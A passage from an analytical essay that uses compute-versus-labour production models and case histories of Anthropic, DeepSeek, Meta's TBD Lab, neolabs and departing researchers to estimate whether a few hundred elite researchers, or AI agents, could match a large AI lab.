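rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

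*A* is the quality of the lab's algorithms today, φ allows for ideas getting easier or harder to find as *A* rises, and θ is a scaling constant. *F* combines research compute *K* with labour *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)*L*^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The weight γ measures how much computing power counts compared with people. When two labs have equally good algorithms, θ and *A*^φ are the same for both and cancel when the labs are compared.

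Whitfill and Wu assumed that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and computing power for the research they want to do. Under that assumption, ε is how strongly computing power per employee responds to the ratio of wages to chip prices. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing power was the cost of renting the chips each company probably used.

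They estimated the elasticity in two ways. The baseline version uses total research compute and gives ε = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that people and computing power replace each other easily. The alternative uses research compute divided by training compute, on the assumption that progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. It gives ε = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, so they read the result as close to zero, meaning that people and computing power are needed in fixed proportions.

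The estimates conflict because computing power became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If chip time becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models take 100 times as much of it to train, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This looks like substitution for researchers if we use the price of a unit of computing power, which was falling, but it suggests that labs could not do without computing power if we use the price of a frontier experiment, which was rising.

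Neither estimate is strong. The largest problem, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, is that labs rarely disclose their research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Every lab therefore appears to run the same number of frontier experiments each year. The alternative version holds training compute fixed, which also fixes research compute, so it can only detect whether labs employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. Whitfill and Wu found no clear sign of this.

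The baseline estimate has a different weakness. Labs bought far more computing power in these years largely because bigger models worked better, but the method may attribute much of the increase to cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the baseline were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the result. The headcounts include sales and office staff, which skews the results unless their share of the staff stayed the same. The two estimates are best used as the ends of a plausible range.

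### A tenth of the computing power

Suppose the 300 researchers have only a tenth of the large lab's computing power. Each entry in the table is the small group's progress as a fraction of the large lab's. The values 0.9 and 0.4 are the small group's research labour as a fraction of the large lab's, before accounting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu do not report γ, the weight on computing power, so the table uses Greenblatt's value of 0.45.

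| Elasticity of substitution | Labour 0.9 (λ = 0.4) | Labour 0.4 (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline) | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0 (fixed proportions, close to Whitfill and Wu's alternative) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A group with a tenth of the computing power falls well behind in every case, even where people and chips can easily replace each other. If research needs people and chips in fixed proportions, λ doesn't matter. Ten percent of the experiments gives 10 percent of the progress, and most of the group's labour is wasted.

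That last result is probably too pessimistic, because it treats taste as a kind of labour, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a multiplier on computing power. If the 300 people get 2.5 times as much out of each experiment, a tenth of the computing power is equivalent to a quarter, and their progress could reach at most 0.25.

The bottom row also assumes that the small group wants to train models as large as the big lab's. If it trained models a tenth of the size, it could run as many experiments near its own frontier as the large lab runs near its own. Whether that would help depends on how many of its discoveries still work in larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little or not at all in small models but more as models grow. In its invented example, mixture of experts (a design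 that uses only part of the network at a time) makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested the design only at the smaller size might reasonably drop it.

The formulas also leave out the people needed to run the chips, prepare the data and serve the users. They treat researchers as interchangeable apart from their ability, so they don't account for a small group lacking the one person who understands chip failures. If Jones is right that growing knowledge makes larger teams necessary, that omission makes the small group look stronger than it is. The formulas also ignore the fact that a two-month training run takes two months however good the staff are. Other omissions make the small group look weaker than it is, because it can use published ideas and hire people who know the results of other labs' experiments.

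They also cover only part of what makes models better. Greenblatt thinks that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. A small group with a large lab's experiment compute but less training compute would fall behind on the gains from larger training runs.

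### SlowCorp and NormalCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the same question with a thought experiment about companies that can do the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp, which resembles a future frontier lab, has 4,000 staff, 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, all only as good as today's median researcher, and one week to work, with enough chips to fit NormalCorp's year of computing into that week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves.

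The thought experiment is meant to test intuitions about automation. According to the argument, anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly should expect a company with faster, better and more numerous researchers to do very well. With λ at 0.7 and Greenblatt's labour exponent, cutting the staff from 4,000 to 800 slows research by a factor of about 1.9. Replacing everyone with median researchers slows it more, by a factor of about 2.5, if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about how much a real company gains from its best people.

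NormalCorp has a core of around 300 people who have worked in AI longer than the rest, and it has perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 people in the field. Most of the others are typical technology employees recruited over a few years. If NormalCorp kept all its chips but only the core staff, it would become the small group in the example above and work at 0.4 to 0.9 times its former speed.

The most serious objection is that labs have adapted to their present ratio of people to computing power. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per employee and SlowCorp has about 625,000. SlowCorp's staff would not know what to do with that many, beyond trying slightly different settings on the largest possible training runs. Its failure would be weak evidence about the value of labour, because a company that had always had so few people would have developed other methods, such as automating routine tests and spreading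 training over more chips so that runs finished sooner.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider a related objection, that companies which balance their spending on staff and chips might lose more from a cut in labour than they would gain from an increase. Similarly, a farm with land and water in balance would lose a lot of wheat with 100 times less water but gain little with 100 times more. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, because the field has already worked with very different ratios of computing power to labour. The computing power behind machine learning has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012. That is a fair point about the long run, but the growth took 12 years, which gave researchers time to adjust.

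The problem is much milder for a group of 300 than for SlowCorp. With all of NormalCorp's chips, each person would have about 33,000, or 13 times as many as each NormalCorp employee has. If computing power triples every year, a lab that doesn't hire will see the same increase per person in a little over two years. A new group given a large lab's chips all at once would probably waste many of them at first, but a group that got them gradually might not.

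### Kaplan's figures for Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that training a frontier model takes less computing power than outsiders had thought. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. One sign of this progress is that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

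An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 3,200 chip-years, or a month on 40,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $56 million, which a small, well-funded company could pay.

Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations for most of the year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A small group without Anthropic's methods might need far more computing power to train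 an equally good model.

Kaplan's total covers only the training of the models themselves, not the experiments that produced those methods. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So the figures are some evidence that a small group could afford to train a frontier model, but not that it could afford the experiments needed to work out how.

Smaller training runs make it easier to test ideas at full size. A lab with a million H100s that spent a third of their time on experiments could run about 105 experiments a year of 10^26 operations each. That is one for every 38 people in a lab of 4,000 researchers, and one for every three in a group of 300. If progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, then models that take less computing power to train loosen that limit and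 make good researchers more valuable.

Anthropic's recent history also suggests that people and computing power work best together. METR estimated that 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year came from AI systems helping its researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more computing power as well. After allowing for this with Greenblatt's formula, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The same argument applies to a company that hires better researchers, so part of the apparent effect of talent may come from the extra computing power the company buys for them.

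### What would losing the best 300 cost?

The same model can estimate what a lab of 4,000 would lose if its best 300 people left. If contributions add together and the best researchers have 3.7 times the median taste, the 300 hold about 16 percent of the lab's total taste. Without them, average taste is 9 percent lower and the lab is slightly smaller, so its progress falls by 12 percent at λ = 0.4 and by 14 percent at λ = 0.7. If the best researchers have 6.25 times the median taste, progress falls by 17 or 18 percent. Across these cases, the lab would lose six to ten weeks of progress a year.

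Hiring 300 replacements of the same quality as the remaining staff reduces the loss only slightly, to 9 percent in the milder case and 14 percent in the worse one, because most of the loss comes from the staff's lower average quality rather than from having fewer people.

The estimate is much higher if the best people multiply everyone else's work by deciding what the lab does. Suppose the people setting directions have 3.7 times the median taste, and all of them leave. The best person left has about 1.9 times the median taste, so the whole lab slows to about half its former speed. Hiring a dozen leaders as good as those who left would reverse most of the slowdown, while hiring 300 ordinary researchers would barely help. On this view, a lab should be willing to pay a great deal for a dozen specific people in a group of 300 and not much extra for the other 288.

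These losses apply to algorithmic progress. If that makes up two-thirds of all progress and the lab keeps building larger computers, its models would improve 8 to 12 percent more slowly on the adding view and about a third more slowly on the multiplying view. The immediate damage would probably be worse, because the formulas leave out the loss of what the 300 know about unfinished projects and the loss of colleagues who follow them.

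Cutting a lab's computing power can slow its algorithmic progress about as much as losing all of its best 300 people and being unable to replace its leaders. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies slow down by capping the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable. In their example of a company's accounts, that share is 64 percent, so a cap of 15 percent would cut it more than fourfold. By Greenblatt's formula, that would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

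The effect on the field as a whole depends on where the 300 go. If they join a rival with plenty of chips, much of the lost progress reappears there. If they start their own company with a tenth of their old lab's computing power, the table suggests it would begin at between 10 and 46 percent of the old lab's speed, and it would spend some time rediscovering what its founders could not take with them.

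## How have small AI labs done against large ones?

The formulas in the last section imply that a few hundred excellent researchers could nearly keep up with a large lab if they had its computing power, but would fall well behind with a tenth of it. Several AI labs began with a few dozen people, and some soon raised billions of dollars, so their records are a rough check on this prediction. The evidence is weak because most of these labs changed their staff, chips and methods at the same time.

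### Who leads, and with how many people

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress. Epoch tracks records for reasoning models separately from the rest. In its data, which run to August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all 23 models that set a record on release.

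Anthropic still led in late November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. These rankings can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among the labs on 4 September, and a single new model, Gemini 4 Argon, put it back in the top three on 30 September.

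The leading AI labs are no longer small. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in late September 2026, according to company securities filing figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Google DeepMind had roughly 6,000 in 2025. These totals include sales, legal and customer support staff, so they overstate the number of researchers.

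The leading labs also spend heavily. Anthropic spent about $12.7 billion in 2025, based on the revenue of $4.59 billion and operating loss of $8.06 billion reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It spent about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing power is its largest expense, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

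### How OpenAI and Anthropic started

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with about ten researchers. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 375 employees. But OpenAI had plenty of computing power in the years when it took the lead. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips.

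Anthropic is the best example of a small lab catching up. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. In February 2024 its Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 on Epoch AI's index, just above the original GPT-4's 126.2. That lead was well within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June, when OpenAI's best model had 128.8. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees throughout 2024, and many were not researchers.

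Anthropic had a small staff but a large budget. In 2024 it had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, so it spent nearly $3.4 billion, or about $3.6 million for each person employed at the end of the year. Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are also among its largest shareholders. Anthropic's record therefore fits the formulas' prediction that a few hundred good researchers can keep up with a larger lab if someone pays for the chips.

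Anthropic's later growth in staff doesn't show that research needs thousands of people. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 40 times its revenue for all of 2024, and a company growing that fast needs many people to serve its customers. The staff numbers don't show how many of the 4,400 people it added work on models.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By those figures, it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, which the richest of the new AI companies could raise. But competing has become more expensive. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

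### DeepSeek

DeepSeek came closer than any other lab to showing that a small elite group could compete without a large lab's budget. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. Press reports put its staff at under 200 when it became famous in January 2025. Liang said in interviews that he mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from China's top universities, because he cared more about ability and curiosity than experience. He also gave his researchers wide freedom to choose projects.

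DeepSeek had substantial computing resources, since High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. The best-known number about DeepSeek, the $5.6 million cost of its V3 model, covers only the final training run, according to the company's own report. That run used 2,048 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries and all the earlier research and experiments. The run's chip-hours equal about 3 percent of the 88 million that 10,000 chips supply in a year. The run would have taken a somewhat larger share of High-Flyer's capacity, because the A100 is slower than the chips DeepSeek used for V3.

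DeepSeek's engineering reduced the computing that V3 needed. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also stored many of the numbers at lower precision, which let each chip do more calculations, and wrote its own software to move data between chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with export rules. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, four points above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

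DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that a small lab could quickly reproduce a new method. OpenAI had released o1 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek started from its pretrained V3 model and used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It favoured attempts that beat the average of their batch. In an early version of R1, this training alone raised the score on a hard school mathematics competition from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. DeepSeek published both the method and the model.

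The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each of DeepSeek's main models since then with the best model available at the time. The last column gives the most recent record-holder that each one beat.

| DeepSeek model | Score | Best model at the time | Gap | Last record-holder it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | o1-mini, four months old |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight months old |
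| V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 12.5 | o3-pro, ten months old |
| V4 Pro, August 2026 update | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, eight months old |

DeepSeek was closest to the leaders just after reasoning models appeared, when the new method still took little computing power to copy. The gap grew as large labs put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, as one would expect if computing power limits a small group. But Chinese labs have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the smallest gap was four months, so DeepSeek's R1 may simply have been their best moment.

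NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's AI testing centre, found that V4 lagged by about eight months. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek had a reason to prefer a lower figure, and the government's estimate is closer to Epoch AI's.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a much more favourable comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But a single benchmark is weak evidence, especially when the best models get most of the questions right. On the broader index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind in November.

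Chips explain part of the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States tightened its rules on Asian data centres that had been renting computing power to Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek has been moving its software to Huawei chips. American labs have also made it harder for other developers to train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. If the accusation is true of DeepSeek, its headcount leaves out some of the work behind its models, much as the count of Johnson's team left out the people who made the U-2's engines.

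Moonshot AI, which reportedly had about 300 employees at the start of 2026, had similar success that July, when its Kimi K3 model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, within three points of Claude Fable 5. By mid-September it was ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) had released better models. A small lab seems able to catch up briefly, but it has to keep releasing new models to stay near the top.

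DeepSeek now appears to think it needs more money. According to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, the company was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan, about $12 billion, ahead of a stock market listing.

### Meta's TBD Lab

Zuckerberg tried a small group inside Meta, one of the world's largest companies. Meta had fallen far behind by April 2025, when it released Llama 4. The mid-sized version, Maverick, scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 12 points below the best model at the time and level with DeepSeek's V3. Williams (2026) recounts in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had tuned special versions of the models for prominent benchmarks and then released different ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit".

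That June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, to hire its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. That was more than Anthropic's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 combined, although Meta also got 49 percent of Scale AI. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, joined Meta in October 2025 after reportedly turning down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed.

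TBD Lab, a flat, elite group of about 50 people, made up less than 2 percent of Meta's AI division. The division had just under 3,000 people after Meta cut about 600 jobs from it in October 2025, sparing TBD Lab. Meta as a whole employed more than 78,000 people at the end of that year. It spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, more than 20 times Anthropic's total spending in 2024.

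The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, ten months after the restructuring. It scored 152.6, six points below the best model at the time, which was half Meta's gap a year earlier. By early August, version 1.2 had reached 155.2, but the leaders had improved more and the gap had grown to seven points. In September, version 1.3 scored 48 on the latest version of Artificial Analysis' index, where the two leading models scored 53. Meta ranked third among the labs that month, until Google moved back ahead.

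Meta's Muse Spark is probably ahead of the DeepSeek model released eight days after version 1.2. Epoch AI scores version 1.2 level with the DeepSeek model, which would be a poor result for a company with Meta's budget. Artificial Analysis scores version 1.3 well ahead, by 48 to 36. Some of the difference may come from the newer version, but Artificial Analysis also gives more weight to long tasks and to questions it keeps private, which are harder to train for.

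Williams suspects that Muse Spark's scores still overstate its usefulness. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are better at the final stage of training, which gives a model its judgement and personality. He predicts that Meta's focus on metrics will help it catch up but not lead. If he is right, Meta's weakness is in research taste rather than resources.

Meta's recovery is good evidence that a company can recover from far behind in about a year by spending heavily. It is less clear that the 50 people were the reason. Meta changed its leaders, data supplier, researchers and computing power within a few months, and any one of these changes might have been enough. The recovery is also measured against Llama 4, which was a low standard.

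The group has had trouble keeping its recruits. At least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. Tulloch announced his departure in September 2026, less than a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had postponed it until Meta launched its Muse assistant and models. *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that he worked in TBD Lab and that his next move was not confirmed.

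### What the neolabs have produced

Investors have put a great deal of money into neolabs, new companies that well-known researchers start to do research before selling products. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, and just over half had published code.

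The venture capital firm Leonis Capital used a much broader count that included robotics companies and Chinese labs. Its report, available in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), found 119 neolabs that had raised a total of $94.3 billion since 2024. Only 16 of the labs disclosed any revenue. Both counts average about $790 million per lab, which would have funded less than three months of Anthropic's activities in 2024.

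Valuations are a poor measure of what a lab has achieved. Leonis Capital points out that a drug company can show investors clinical trial results, but neolabs have no common milestones, so investors look at the founders and who else has joined. A high valuation then helps the lab recruit, because its shares can compete with offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from larger companies. Mistral and the robotics company Skild were both valued at $14 billion, though Mistral had annual revenue of about $400 million and Skild had $30 million.

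Failure is also hard to see. Leonis Capital notes that the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character kept their strategic value even when the companies could not continue alone. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired most of the leading staff and paid the companies for licences. Investors can recover much of their money through such deals, so a group may look financially successful even if it never matched a large lab.

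The table gives staff, money and results for five prominent neolabs. Some of the staff figures are old, because these companies seldom publish them.

| Neolab | Staff | Money raised | Last reported valuation | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About 20 in early 2025 | $8 billion | $32 billion | No model on Epoch AI's list |
| Thinking Machines | About 30 at launch in February 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Tinker; the Inkling models, scoring up to 150.2 |
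| Reflection AI | About 60 in October 2025 | More than $2 billion | $8 billion | Beam, announced but not yet released |
| Flapping Airplanes | Not disclosed | About $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion in January 2026 | No product |
| Discovery Loop | 43 in December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | No product |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and plans to release only one product, a safe superintelligence. When the lab had raised $3 billion, he argued in an interview that it was closer to the large labs than its budget suggested, because they use so much of their computing power to serve customers and build products that they have much less left for research. His argument is reasonable, and the lab's $8 billion is more than twice what Anthropic spent in 2024. But Sutskever has published too little for outsiders to judge whether the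 money is producing better ideas.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with a team that included several of her old colleagues. The company raised $2 billion before it had a product, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025). In late 2025 it tried to raise more at a $50 billion valuation, four times its earlier one, and failed. In January 2026 two of its founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

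The company still released its own models in July 2026. Inkling scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index and its smaller version 150.2, about what GPT-5 had scored 11 months earlier. That is a strong start for a company that had opened 17 months before, though its valuation was not evidence for or against such a result. Its next model, the small Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' index in November, but Artificial Analysis found no better score among models that use as few parameters at a time.

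Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build models that anyone can download and run. Nvidia was among its investors. The company says its first large model, Beam, compares well with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and needs less computing power. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index, a score Google had passed in November 2025. If the company is right, Beam would be the best downloadable model from an American start-up but about a year behind the frontier.

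Flapping Airplanes is trying to train models with much less data and computing power. Its founder, Ben Spector, was a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford when he raised $180 million in January 2026. He told The Wall Street Journal that the winners are "small teams of brilliant young people" who see a problem in a new way, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. By October he had raised another $1 billion and still had nothing to sell, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. If he succeeds, a small lab would no longer need as many chips as a large one, but large labs could use the same method once they learned of it, and they would still have more chips.

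Discovery Loop has the most experienced founders. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked with him for 14 to 30 years. Dean wrote in his announcement that they want to automate machine learning, science and engineering (reproduced in Jacobs, *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*). The company closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion on 2 December, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. That is about $28 million for each of its 43 people.

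Dean's company hires selectively. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that it received thousands of applications in its first 24 hours and held more than 400 interviews in person. It hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed. Three of the team have won the ACM Prize in Computing. Dean wrote that, by several measures, each person is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he didn't publish the measures. The team built a file system and a job scheduler in a few weeks, which is impressive, though the founders had built such systems before at Google.

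Within weeks of seeking $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, Discovery Loop was reportedly trying to raise more at $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. The company had released nothing in between that would justify a fivefold increase. Google's parent, Alphabet, invests in the company and supplies its computing power, so this small group depends on a large institution.

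Most neolabs are too young to call failures. Money and a famous founder have not guaranteed a strong model, but Anthropic took about three years to match OpenAI's best model, and no neolab founded since 2024 has had that long. Safe Superintelligence, for example, will not be three years old until June 2027.

### When leading researchers leave

When leading researchers leave a lab, the results can show how much it depended on them and how well they do without it. OpenAI has lost leading researchers in two waves. The first, in 2020 and 2021, included Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and the rest of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI still released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had the leading model for nearly a year, until Anthropic overtook it. Evidently, Amodei's group could repeat OpenAI's success elsewhere, and OpenAI could carry on without them. The split gave the field a second frontier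 lab and did not slow its progress.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Murati and several others followed that autumn. Since Murati's departure, reasoning models have set 12 records on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI made nine of them. Neither Sutskever's new lab nor Murati's has come close to a record. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the institution matters more than its star researchers. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 two weeks before Murati resigned, and its later models built on work that began while she and Sutskever were there. It also had far more computing power than either new lab.

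Meta's first Llama team is a less favorable example. Researchers from the team left in 2023 to found Mistral, but their departure did not visibly hurt Meta at first. A year later, its Llama 3.1 scored 129.0, one point below the best model in the world. Llama 4 failed nine months after that. Mistral did well initially, but by April 2026 its Medium 3.5 model scored 142.5, about 19 points behind the frontier. Its Large 4, released in October, was the strongest model from outside the United States and China.

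xAI lost half its founders as it grew. Musk started it in 2023 with 11 co-founders and built a data centre with 200,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. By July 2025 its Grok 4 model was within a point of the record. By February 2026 six of the 12 founders had left, and that August Grok 4.6 was six points behind. The departures may have slowed the company, though its merger with SpaceX in February 2026 would have distracted it anyway.

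Google is the most recent case. On 5 August 2026 Dean and several other leaders of its Gemini models left. The same day, Alphabet reorganised its AI division and Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role. The largest version of the newest Gemini, planned for June, was already late. Eight weeks after the departures, Google was back in the top three. A lab cannot plan, train and test a new frontier model in eight weeks, so the people who left probably did much of the work behind Google's return, and the timing does not show that Google did better without them.

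These cases share two weaknesses. Like inventors who change jobs, researchers choose when to leave, often when a project is in trouble or an investor makes a large offer. A lab's difficulties may therefore have caused the departures rather than resulted from them. Labs also replace the researchers they lose. Anthropic's own researchers now leave to found companies. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that two of them, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left in December 2025. Six months later, Anthropic held the record again.

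The delay between losing top researchers and a fall in output may matter most. When eminent biomedical scientists died suddenly, their collaborators' output took several years to fall. AI research moves faster, so the delay at a lab may be a year or two, about as long as Meta took to release Llama 4 after losing the first Llama team.

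## Do AI agents let a small group do the work of a large one?

A small lab that can't hire enough people can now give some of the work to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A lab can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If agents could do most of what a large research staff does, a few dozen people with good research taste might need almost no staff.

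### What agents have done so far

The largest known example comes from mathematics. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down and produce infinite speeds. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they proved that the equations can break down. Another AI model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

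Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would cost about $3.3 million at an assumed price of $25 per million, plus the cost of everything the agents read. A well-funded group of 30 people could pay that. The need to coordinate did not stop the agents either. There were about 50 million possible pairs of agents but only 2.7 million messages, so most pairs can't have communicated directly.

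It is harder to say how many people contributed to the proof, because press reports focus on the number of agents. OpenAI credited "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers", according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. The agents also ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI had about 4,500 staff that spring, so whoever directed the run relied on the work of many others.

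Two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had also been working on the same family of problems with several language models, including OpenAI's Codex. They solved a version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour of a breakthrough. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. OpenAI said it had not looked at their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The two researchers got close to one of the most famous problems in mathematics with the help of AI models, but OpenAI overtook them in less than a week using 10,000 agents.

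Agents also do research on AI itself. Jaffe and Sherburn write that agents are now nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimisation problems similar to those frontier labs work on.

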